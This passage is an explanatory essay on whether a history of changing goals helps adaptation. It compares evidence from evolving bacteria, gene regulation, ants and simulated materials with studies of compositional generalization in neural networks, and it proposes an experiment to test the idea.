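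The repeat resembles the genetic triggers in Parter and colleagues' circuits, but evolution in the circuits changed what a mutation did rather than how often it occurred. In the bacteria, suitable mutations already existed in many genes, and the repeat made one of them far more frequent and easy to reverse.

### Did selection among lineages matter?

The history of the repeat shows how immediate benefits and selection among lineages can work together. Before the repeat became important, the regulatory gene had acquired 24 mutations, each of which switched its lineage to the form it needed at the time. Some of them restored a weakened gene by increasing its transcription, which eventually rose 30-fold. Selection within the tubes favored these mutations only because they restored the cellulose-free form, but they also made the first duplication of the repeat more likely, because heavily transcribed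 DNA tends to mutate more.

Selection among lineages then favored the duplication over other mutations that disabled the gene equally well. Lineages with the duplication were about five times as likely to survive the next switch. This largely avoids the foresight puzzle, because a lineage that switched poorly soon died out and a better one replaced it.

Barnett and colleagues calculate that all four populations would have died out early if surviving lineages had not replaced extinct ones. However, they ran no parallel populations without replacement, so the experiment does not measure how much selection among lineages added to selection among cells. They call their regime contrived and expect such strict selection to be rare in nature. Bacteria that infect animals are a likely exception, because they repeatedly face immune defenses and often pass through bottlenecks of a few cells. Many of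 these bacteria have similar mutation-prone repeats in genes that affect how they interact with their host.

### New speed, old goals

By the end, the successful lineage had met each of the two forms about 40 times. Its reliable switching was therefore memory of forms it had already met, like a circuit's quick adaptation when G2 returned.

Barnett and colleagues also tested the bacteria under one new condition, faster switching. They founded 32 lineages from a cell with one extra copy of the repeat, reduced the population size 30-fold and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these died out at the next one. The survivors had instead expanded the repeat. After ten switches, lineages had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16. The mechanism could therefore adapt to a new rate of change, but the two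 forms the cells had to produce were the same as before.

Another result comes closer to showing a benefit beyond the familiar goals. When mat-formers switched to the cellulose-free form through the repeat, 21 percent of the switches came with an additional mutation, compared with 6 percent when they switched through other mutations. Several of these additional mutations affected how the cells move and sense their surroundings. Two of them together raised the fitness of mat-formers by about 40 percent, although others had little measurable effect. Barnett and colleagues suggest that lineages that switch early have more time to adapt in other ways. This could also help in a new environment, but only if the old switch were still useful there, which they did not test.

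Barnett and colleagues suggest how such memories could lead to generalization. Bacteria often have several mutation-prone genes, each shaped by its own history. Ten genes that each switch independently between two states allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, most of which the lineage may never have needed. This variety would prepare bacteria for new-combination goals, and the researchers cite the 2008 study for comparison. Their own bacteria evolved only one such switch, so the experiment could not test this idea.

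### A gene that stays close to AND and OR

Readiness that evolved in nature is harder to interpret, because nobody knows the full list of past goals. One example is the *lac* operon, a group of genes that the bacterium *Escherichia coli* uses to digest lactose. Its control region responds to two signals and is most active when both are present. *Plasticity of the cis-Regulatory Input Function of a Gene* (Mayo, Setty and colleagues, 2006) describes the normal response as intermediate between AND and OR. The researchers made variants with three to nine mutations in the sites where regulatory proteins bind, and measured 12 of them at 88 combinations of signal levels.

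The 12 variants resembled AND, OR, something in between, or a switch that responds mainly to one signal, and none resembled XOR or EQ. Mutations thus turned one sensible response into another, much as mutations in circuits evolved under varying goals tended to produce functions within the goal language.

But the physics of the control region could explain this without any history of varying goals. One signal activates a protein that promotes transcription and the other disables a protein that blocks it, so both signals can only raise the gene's activity. Of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, only six never switch off when an input is added: AND, OR, the two that copy one input, and the two that are always on or always off. The mathematical model of Mayo and colleagues allows the same six. A control region with the same parts would have the same bias even if its bacteria had always lived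 under constant conditions.

The choice of variants may also overstate how adaptable the region is. The researchers first screened 62 variants, found that 37 produced no detectable signal in any of four test conditions, and chose the 12 from the rest. The mutations were also not a random sample, because the researchers chose their positions and designed them to make binding sites much stronger or weaker.

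Mayo and colleagues propose comparing the responses of species that live in different environments. If mutations could produce different functions in species with the same arrangement of binding sites, and those differences matched the species' histories, physics alone could not explain the bias. Without such a comparison, the *lac* results are evidence of biased variation, but not of memory or generalization.

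### Ants that can still make supersoldiers

Researchers have induced very large soldiers, called supersoldiers, in several species of *Pheidole* ants. A few species produce them naturally, alongside small workers and ordinary large-headed soldiers. Rajakumar and colleagues combined hormone treatments, measurements of gene activity, family trees and field observations to study how this caste evolved (*Supersoldier ants created in the lab by reactivating ancestral genes*, 2012). They concluded that the caste had evolved at least twice independently from an ancestral potential to produce supersoldiers.

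The potential may have gone unused for less time than the 45 to 60 million years sometimes given. *Macroevolutionary integration of phenotypes within and across ant worker castes* puts the age of the whole genus at about 37 million years. Even that would be a very long time for an unused ability to last, since mutations should gradually destroy anything that selection does not maintain. The circuits lost their readiness within tens of generations once the goal stopped changing and selection favored small size.

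One explanation is that the developmental process behind this ability stayed in use. Ordinary soldiers also develop by growing larger than other workers, and selection maintains that process in every generation. If a supersoldier needs little more than a stronger dose of the same hormonal signal, the ability to make one would persist as a by-product. This would be an example of what Gerhart and Kirschner call weak regulatory linkage, and it would not require a stored memory of the caste.

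In another ant, a new soldier caste appears to combine existing patterns of growth. *Bigger Helpers in the Ant Cataglyphis bombycina* reports that the soldiers' growth rates always matched those of either workers or queens. *Phenotypic plasticity and modularity allow for the production of novel mosaic phenotypes* likewise explains new ant forms as combinations of queen and worker parts. Both cases look more like meeting a new-combination goal than meeting an old goal again. But every ant colony already needs both queens and workers, so these cases do not show that a history of changing environments made the combinations possible.

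Selection may also have occasionally acted on supersoldiers. McGill University's *Back to the future* reports that a few supersoldier-like ants were found in nature where the caste does not normally occur. In National Geographic's *Return of the supersoldier ants*, Ehab Abouheif, who led the research, suggests that colonies keep such anomalies alive by feeding them, as long as they are too rare to be a burden. A colony could then test an unusual form without depending on it, and some species could eventually keep it.

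If the common ancestor had supersoldiers, their return is memory of a past phenotype. If it had only the potential to make them, the caste was new when it first appeared, and the potential needs some other explanation. In either case, nobody has compared these ants with a lineage with a different history of environments.

Comparisons between species often leave it unclear whether past selection helps organisms adapt to conditions they have never met. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* describes evidence that species tend to evolve in the directions in which their traits already vary most. This could mean that development restricts evolution, or that past selection shaped development to produce variation in useful directions. The review favors a large role for selection and cites wildflower populations from different habitats whose traits have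 come to vary together in different ways. However, these differences could help each population adapt only to the kind of habitat it evolved in.

### Materials trained on two goals

Researchers can record the whole history of a simulated system, and the system does not have to be alive. In *Learning to learn by using nonequilibrium training protocols for adaptable materials*, Falk, Wu and colleagues (2023) applied the method of alternating goals to simulated materials. They chose pairs of goals with no obvious parts in common, unlike the goals in the 2008 study.

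One material was a network of 83 springs whose stiffness a design program could adjust. Straining the network at one site had to move a distant pair of points apart under one goal and together under the other. The two finished networks typically differed in about 50 springs when the program worked on each goal separately, but some pairs of networks differed in as few as five when it switched goals every 50 steps.

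Other networks had to change their Poisson's ratio. A material with a positive ratio bulges sideways when squeezed lengthwise, and one with a negative ratio narrows. The program could only remove springs. Alternating between the goals reduced the difference between the two designs from 40–70 springs to about 20. However, only 25 of 500 networks could switch after this training, whereas 94 of 500 succeeded when the program trained for each goal separately. Faster alternation generally produced more adaptable designs but fewer successes.

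The third material was a chain of 13 units that had to curl into a spiral around either its head or its tail. Training for one spiral alone made the other unstable. Alternating between the two made both stable, and the first contacts to form determined which spiral resulted, so changing a few attractions between units was enough to switch the outcome. The chain trained this way resembles the RNA molecules evolved under varying goals, whose alternative shapes had energies close to that of the main shape.

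Falk and colleagues trained each material on two goals and measured how easily it switched between them. They did not test any unseen goals, so their results show memory of those two goals. They suggest the method would work with more than two goals but did not try it.

Memory without shared parts was easier to achieve in the materials than in the circuits, where only exceptional pairs of unrelated goals allowed rapid switching. The materials switched rapidly even between goals that nobody had selected for being close. One likely reason is that a material with many adjustable parts can meet each goal in many ways, so some solution to one goal is more likely to lie close to a solution to the other. As this explanation predicts, smaller spring networks succeeded less often and had to change a larger fraction of their springs.

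Being ready to adapt also made the materials more fragile. Networks trained by alternation for a high Poisson's ratio had on average one or two springs whose removal destroyed that property, while networks trained for a single goal had none. Genomes at the edge of a neutral network are similarly sensitive.

### Where a memory ends

In *Learning by training*, Zu and Goodrich (2025) tested simulated materials on targets outside their training range. Each material was a packing of 128 soft disks in 32 adjustable sizes. A program changed the sizes until the packing had a chosen Poisson's ratio. In the main example, the target went from 0.5 down to 0 in steps of 0.1 and back up, for 23 cycles.

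Before these cycles, the program could not reach the test targets within 10,000 steps. Afterward, it reached every tested target between 0 and 0.5 in under 1,000 steps, and when it returned to 0.5, the disks were almost exactly the same sizes as before. Once a target lay outside that range, the program needed more than ten times as many steps, and the disks no longer returned to the same sizes.

We can see why by picturing the Poisson's ratio as height on a landscape in which each position is a set of disk sizes. Training moves uphill or downhill by the steepest route. The slope changes abruptly wherever two disks come into contact or separate, which creates creases. An uphill path can meet a crease where the ground on both sides slopes up toward it. The path then follows the crease, but it takes a different route down, so each cycle shifts the disk sizes a little. The shifts stop once the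 path just touches a crease at the top of the range and another at the bottom. The packing can then move back and forth between these points without lasting change, but going any further makes it follow a crease again.

The packings therefore retain a memory of the limits of their training range. Success within that range is weak evidence of generalization, because a packing trained from 0.5 to 0.4 passes through 0.45 on the way. Beyond the range, even very similar targets were usually hard to reach. The boundary was not sharp in every measurement, though. In one example with a lower range, the program still needed few steps to reach targets below the lower limit. Zu and Goodrich also found packings that never settled into a reversible cycle.

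These goals differ only in the value of one number and have no separate parts to recombine, so the result does not contradict the claim about modular goals. It does show that a new goal's similarity to past goals is not enough for an advantage.

### An experiment that could decide

Parter and colleagues suggested testing their theory by comparing organisms that evolved in varying environments with organisms from relatively constant ones. If the first group adapted faster, that would support a role for variation, but it would not show that shared parts mattered or that the organisms could adapt to conditions their ancestors had never met.

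A stronger test could use microbes with two traits, A and B, that can each be on or off. For each trait, some conditions would have to reward having it on and others having it off. Otherwise, the microbes could evolve one phenotype that does well everywhere and never need to switch. Researchers would then evolve four groups of populations and hold back the combination in which both traits are off.

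| Group | Past environments reward |
|---|---|
| Shared parts | A and B on; only A on; only B on |
| Parts that always switch together | Only A on; only B on |
| No shared parts | Only A on; other environments that reward unrelated traits |
| Constant | Only A on |

Every population would finish in the environment that rewards having only A on, then move to the one that rewards having both off. All four groups would start with similar phenotypes, and none would have encountered the new goal before. The theory predicts that the group with shared parts adapts fastest.

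The group whose traits always switch together has been exposed to both states of each trait. If it adapted as fast as the group whose traits switch independently, remembering the separate states would be enough to explain the advantage. If it adapted more slowly, the advantage would depend on having learned that the traits can change independently. The group without shared parts would show how much change alone contributes.

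A and B would ideally be traits that share regulators at the start, because evolution could then either separate them or leave them linked. If separate genes controlled them from the start, every group would already have independent modules, as all the RNA molecules did.

Researchers would also have to measure mutation rates. Two of the four bacterial populations in the 2025 experiment became ready for change by mutating more across the whole genome, which could speed up adaptation to any goal. A test in an unrelated environment would help reveal this, since an advantage that comes from shared parts should disappear there. The groups would need many replicate populations, because only one of those four evolved a specific switch. After testing the held-out combination, researchers could impose a condition that requires a new state of trait A to see whether the microbes can also cope with a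 novel module.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment, though others have used parts of the method. Poelwijk, de Vos and Tans (2011), in *Tradeoffs and Optimality in the Evolution of Gene Regulation*, built a genetic module controlled by the *lac* repressor and found that its regulation evolved to the best response in variable environments. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, describe an experiment that selected *E. coli* for a changed fluorescent color. Bacteria with two copies of the fluorescent gene accumulated more mutations than bacteria with one, but did not consistently reach the new color faster. Like the proposed test, that experiment measured adaptation to a new goal, but it compared bacteria with different numbers of gene copies instead of different evolutionary histories.

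An experiment with microbes might find no advantage simply because it ended too early. The bacteria of Barnett and colleagues went through about 40 switches before the decisive repeat began to spread, and the whole experiment took three years. The circuits of Parter and colleagues had time for about 5,000 switches. Researchers could avoid misreading such a result by first testing whether the populations had become faster at returning to known goals. A population that has not yet formed a memory of its past goals provides little evidence about whether such a history can lead to generalization.

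## Does training-task structure predict adaptation in neural networks?

The structure of a neural network's training tasks partly predicts how well it adapts to new tasks. Networks trained by gradient descent can often perform unseen combinations of familiar parts if the training tasks link those parts together and contain no misleading regularities. Researchers call this compositional generalization, and it corresponds to meeting a new-combination goal. Success also depends on the network's architecture and size, and on whether training includes intermediate results. There is less evidence on novel modules, and it differs from what Parter and colleagues found in circuits.

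### What gradient descent changes

Evolution relies on random mutation and selection, whereas gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error on the training examples, then adjusts all the weights together to reduce it. A few steps of training may produce a coordinated change that evolution could reach only through many separate mutations.

Researchers also usually mix the training tasks instead of presenting one for a while and then another. Unlike the circuits, the network doesn't have to preserve its solution to one task while it is rewarded only for a different one. Good performance on the training tasks is therefore unremarkable, and evidence of adaptation has to come from performance on unseen tasks.

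Studies measure success in two ways. In some, the network receives a description of an unseen task and must perform it immediately. In others, it first gets examples of the task and some further training, which is closer to how Parter and colleagues measured adaptation.

### Which combinations does a network need to see?

The canteen example can show how few combinations may be enough. Suppose the canteen has four soups and four main dishes, and a lunch costs the price of its soup plus the price of its main dish. The menu lists only totals, and we have seen the totals for six of the 16 possible lunches.

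| | Fish | Pasta | Rice | Beans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato soup | 7 | 6 | held out | held out |
| Lentil soup | 8 | held out | held out | held out |
| Pea soup | held out | held out | 5 | 4 |
| Onion soup | held out | held out | 6 | held out |

With fish, lentil soup costs 1 more than tomato soup, so lentil soup with pasta must cost 7. In the same way, onion soup with beans must cost 5. But we can't work out the price of tomato soup with rice, although we have seen each in other meals. Tomato soup might cost 2 and fish 5, or tomato soup 3 and fish 4. The listed prices fit either way, as long as we adjust the prices of lentil soup and pasta to match.

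If we also know that tomato soup with rice costs 6, we can work out the prices of the other seven lunches. Completing a table with r rows and c columns requires at least r + c − 1 known totals, and these must link all the soups and main dishes together.

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally*, proved a similar result for neural networks. Each of their modules was a set of weights, and each task came from a "teacher" network whose weights were a weighted sum of a few modules. A "student" network of the same form saw only the teacher's inputs and outputs. If the student matched the teacher perfectly on the training tasks, it could match it on every combination of modules, provided that:

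- every module appeared in training,
- no group of modules appeared only in isolation from the rest, and
- the student was no larger than the teacher.

The number of training tasks this takes grows only in proportion to the number of modules.

Their example has six modules. Training on the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6 covers them all, yet the student can fail on the pair 1–6. This is because no training task links modules 1 to 3 with modules 4 to 6, so the student can arrange its neurons in a different order for each group. The mismatch doesn't affect the training tasks, but a task that adds modules from both groups combines the wrong neurons. Adding the pair 3–4 to the training set links the groups and fixes this.

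Schug and colleagues also trained networks on limited data, holding out a quarter of the module combinations. For each unseen task, a network received 256 examples and brief further training. Their modular system was a hypernetwork, which generates the weights of another network by mixing stored modules. They compared it with MAML, a method that trains an ordinary network's starting weights so that a few further steps adapt it to a task. The table shows accuracy with eight modules.

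| Modules per training task | Hypernetwork, training tasks | Hypernetwork, unseen tasks | MAML, training tasks | MAML, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 27% | 65% | 47% |
| Up to 2 | 97% | 96% | 61% | 61% |
| Up to 4 | 96% | 96% | 63% | 63% |

When each training task used a single module, nothing linked the modules, and the hypernetwork failed on unseen tasks. Once some tasks combined two modules, it performed almost as well on unseen combinations as on familiar ones.

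The comparison with MAML is weaker evidence for modular architecture than it first appears. MAML's accuracy was equally low on unseen combinations and on its training tasks, so its main difficulty was with the tasks themselves. The difference in generalization was clearer with four modules and up to two per task, where MAML's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points on unseen combinations and the hypernetwork's fell by 7.

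Better evidence that task structure matters comes from a simulated grid world in which an agent collected colored objects according to changing preferences. Each set of preferences combined up to three of eight modules. When Schug and colleagues split the modules into groups that never appeared together in training, the hypernetworks' errors on unseen combinations rose noticeably. The number of training combinations stayed about the same, so the difference must have come from which ones the networks had trained on.

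Two further results show that this ability can be narrow. A hypernetwork trained on tasks with up to two modules scored 96 percent on unseen pairs, but 78 percent on tasks with four modules and 33 percent on tasks with all eight. When one module was missing from training, hypernetworks did worse than MAML on tasks that needed it.

Parter and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their circuits. Those with a modular history adapted faster to goals with a novel module. The results probably differ because of what can change during adaptation. A hypernetwork adapts by remixing its stored modules, which doesn't help if the right one is missing, whereas MAML can change every weight and mutation can change any wire in a circuit.

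### When adding up the parts is not enough

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out what a simpler class of learners can do with unseen combinations. Their kernel models keep a fixed set of internal features and learn only how to weight them, which approximates how some wide neural networks learn. For an input with two parts, z₁ and z₂, the output on training examples has the form

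f = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term stores a separate value for each pair, so the model can fit any training data. It has no stored value for an unseen pair, so it can use only the sum of the first two terms. That is enough to price unseen lunches, but not to infer that A matches C after learning that A matches B and B matches C, because no sum of one value for A and another for C can express whether two items match.

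Adding the effects of separate changes fails to predict the unseen circuit goal (x EQ y) OR (w EQ z). G2 and G3 each make one of the two changes that turn G1 into this goal, so an additive prediction is the output for G2 plus the output for G3 minus the output for G1. When x and y differ and w and z also differ, all three outputs are 1, so the prediction is 1, but the correct output is 0. If predictions above ½ count as 1, this method gets only 4 of the 16 rows right. The two changes do combine correctly in the 11-gate layout described earlier, because there they alter the wiring that produces the output instead of the output itself.

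Kernel models can also fall short on problems that really are additive. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, each of two items has a hidden value from −4 to 4, and the model must give the sum. Training covers only pairs in which at least one value is 0. These make up 17 of the 81 pairs, which is exactly the r + c − 1 that the canteen's table requires. Yet the model shrinks every unseen sum by the factor

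m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where p is the number of values whose full row and column appear in training, and S measures how strongly the features represent each single item. S is ½ if they represent only single items, and less if they also represent pairs. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is about 0.67, so the model answers 4 when the correct sum is 6. Training on three full rows and columns raises m to about 0.86. The shortfall arises because the model stores part of each training answer under the specific pair, where it is of no use for new ones.

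Leaving combinations out of training can also create a false rule. In another task, the context determines which of two features gives the answer. The hardest version leaves out every case with feature 1 in category 2 and feature 2 in category 1.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Answer in context 1 | Answer in context 2 | Used in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
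| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |

A model that ignores the features and answers 1 in context 1 and 2 in context 2 is right in two-thirds of the training cases but always wrong in the held-out cases. Similarly, in the networks of Kouvaris and colleagues, chance relations among three past targets made one unseen phenotype especially hard to produce.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found both problems in deep networks trained on images. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers all underestimated unseen sums. On the context task, they did better than chance when training left out only a few feature combinations and worse than chance when it left out the whole category pair. So training can lead a network to the wrong rule even when the training tasks share the relevant components with the new task.

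### When is a combination really new?

A combination that is new to a network can still be a task it was trained on. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to apply sequences of functions to strings of six letters. They trained some models only on the final string and others also on the string after each step.

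In one set of experiments, the functions were six random letter substitutions, and every sequence of them had a different overall effect. The models trained on 80 percent of the possible sequences and were tested on the rest. Models that had seen only the final strings scored zero at every length from two to six steps, while models trained step by step were nearly perfect.

Models trained on final strings did much better with functions such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. Pruthi and colleagues traced this to sequences that look different but do the same thing, at least for some strings. Accuracy was 4 percent when no unseen sequence matched the overall effect of a training sequence and 70 percent when all of them did. Similarly, further training helped the pretrained language model Llama 3 8B predict the output of computer programs mainly when those programs did the same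 job as programs in the training set.

Pruthi and colleagues propose calling a combination new only if its overall function is new. The unseen circuit goals meet this criterion because each has a truth table that no past goal had.

Their results also show that the training signal can matter more than the set of tasks. Both kinds of transformer were trained on the same sequences, but only the kind also trained on intermediate results could recombine the substitutions. The circuits were scored only on final outputs, yet they still evolved modules that computed the parts. The two cases are hard to compare, though, because the circuits had many generations to adapt to a new goal, while the transformers had to succeed immediately. A transformer that scores zero at first might still learn the new sequence quickly.

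The accuracy of both kinds of transformer fell steadily as the positions of functions in the test sequences differed more from those covered in training. A model that has mostly applied a function as the first step cannot necessarily apply it as the third.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) distinguishes two things a model must be able to do: identify reusable modules in its training data, then connect them in new ways. The hypernetworks trained on one module at a time performed each training task well, so they appear to have failed at connecting the modules.

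### Can scale replace a modular design?

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested ordinary networks with no built-in modules. Each task again combined a few weight modules from a larger set, but this time the network received a description of the task and had to perform it without further training. They held out between 12.5 and 99.9 percent of the tasks from training.

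Generalization improved as the number of training tasks grew and, given enough data, as the networks became larger. With 16 modules and three per task, the networks predicted the outputs of unseen tasks perfectly (R² = 1.00) when the task description represented the modules simply, such as by naming them. When the description scrambled the modules or consisted only of examples, R² was still between 0.95 and 0.98.

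Redhardt and colleagues explain this by comparing the size of two solutions. A network that memorizes must store every combination of modules, but they proved that an ordinary network can approximate the general rule with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. For example, going from 16 modules to 32 raises the number of ways to choose three from 560 to 4,960, almost nine times as many, but at most roughly doubles the neurons needed for the general rule. As the family of tasks grows, the general solution becomes much simpler than memorizing.

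This agrees with Frank's view that more parameters can help, at least in networks trained by gradient descent. But in the earlier experiments by Schug and colleagues, students with far more neurons and modules than the teacher recovered its modules less well when the tasks were discrete combinations. Those students had to infer each task from examples, and they could store separate solutions in their spare modules.

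Scale also doesn't make up for a poor choice of training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues stress that the training tasks must cover the range of possible tasks well enough. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount and diversity of training data separately for vision models and found that diversity drove generalization. They also found that two large pretrained models, DINO and CLIP, performed above chance on unseen combinations but far from perfectly.

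*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) shows how much the choice of training combinations can matter. Including every part of the instructions somewhere in training was not enough for robots to generalize well to unseen tasks. But when the researchers chose 16 of the 64 tasks so that every pair of parts appeared together at least once, robots trained on those 16 succeeded in 78.2 percent of attempts at unseen tasks. The overall success rate after training on all 64 was almost the same, at 78.6 percent.

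In another robot study, *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), the robot always trained on a third of the possible commands. With six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, its success rate on unseen commands was 85.1 percent. With four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns, it was 29 percent. The larger vocabulary gave the robot 60 training commands instead of 16, but those commands may also have covered a larger share of the possible word pairs. If the researchers chose the commands at random, about 13 percent of verb–adjective pairs would be missing from training with the larger vocabulary and 29 percent with the smaller one.

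A network has less to learn when its architecture matches the task. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) compared three designs on functions that transform two inputs separately, add the results and transform the sum. A network with a separate channel for each input generalized far outside its training range. On a bell-shaped function, its two channels produced the squares of the inputs, up to scale, which are the terms that function adds. This advantage came from wiring the researchers chose, whereas the circuits had to evolve theirs.

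Coverage thus determines what a network could learn from its training tasks, while architecture, size and the training signal affect whether it does. Task structure best predicts adaptation when these other factors are constant, as in the experiment that separated preferences into groups. Studies of compositional generalization mostly compare one varied set of tasks with another, rather than with a single fixed task as the 2008 study did. They therefore provide little evidence on whether changing tasks in itself helps.

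### A change of size that works on many shapes

*On Growth and Form, and Function* (Hartl, Montero and colleagues, 2026) connects gradient-trained networks directly to facilitated variation. It uses neural cellular automata, grids of model cells that all run the same small neural network. Each cell responds to its neighbors, and together the cells grow a picture from a single cell. Gradient descent, not evolution, set the network's 12,416 parameters.

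The researchers first trained the system to grow 120 different emojis. All 120 shared one set of weights, the scaffold, and each emoji had its own change to those weights. They then froze the scaffold and these changes, and trained two new changes on a single fish emoji, one controlling its width and the other its height. The training targets were the 25 combinations of five widths and five heights.

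Each of the two changes had rank one, which means that the change to a layer's weights is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. Changing a 96 × 96 layer this way takes 192 numbers instead of 9,216. Across both layers, each change used 320 numbers, or 2.6 percent of the network's parameter count. The complete weights were

W = W₀ + ΔW_emoji + β_x Δ_x + β_y Δ_y

where W₀ is the scaffold, Δ_x and Δ_y are the changes for width and height, and β_x and β_y set how strongly each applies.

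The same two changes also resized other emojis, including a different fish, a lizard and a fire extinguisher, without further training. The emojis' internal details mostly stayed in proportion. The changes also worked for some sizes outside the training range.

Training covered the fish at every size and every emoji at its normal size. In a table with emojis as rows and sizes as columns, that is one full row and one full column. The other entries were new combinations of a familiar shape and a familiar size. Adding works here even though growth is far from additive, because it is the weights that are added, and the cells then grow a complete picture from the result.

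The shared scaffold is probably essential. Hartl and colleagues do not expect such changes to transfer between independently trained automata, because these may store the same function in different neurons. The same mismatch caused Schug's student network to fail when nothing linked its two groups of modules.

The researchers describe their reusable changes as a "minimal computational analogue of facilitated variation". As with the finch's beak, adjusting one number resizes a whole shape while its parts stay matched. But training found the useful directions by following gradients toward resized pictures, rather than by random mutation. Hartl and colleagues note that uncoordinated changes to the weights usually disrupt such automata. Mutation could use these directions only if the genome had a heritable setting that adjusts all 320 numbers together. The experiment also didn't vary the set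 of training emojis, so it can't show whether the structure of the training tasks made the changes reusable.

Some useful directions emerged without training for a particular transformation. The researchers trained about 25,000 more emoji-specific changes on the same scaffold and looked for patterns among them. They found directions that altered width or height, added a black outline, or split a shape into two copies. These were less precise than the two trained changes. Some showed a form of pleiotropy, because the directions for width and height also altered brightness and the one for outlines also made the emojis smaller.

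The ability to regrow after damage did not transfer from one automaton to another. Hartl and colleagues trained an automaton to regrow and subtracted from its weights those of a version that grew the same emoji without this ability. They then added the difference to the weights of an automaton for another emoji. That automaton largely stopped working.
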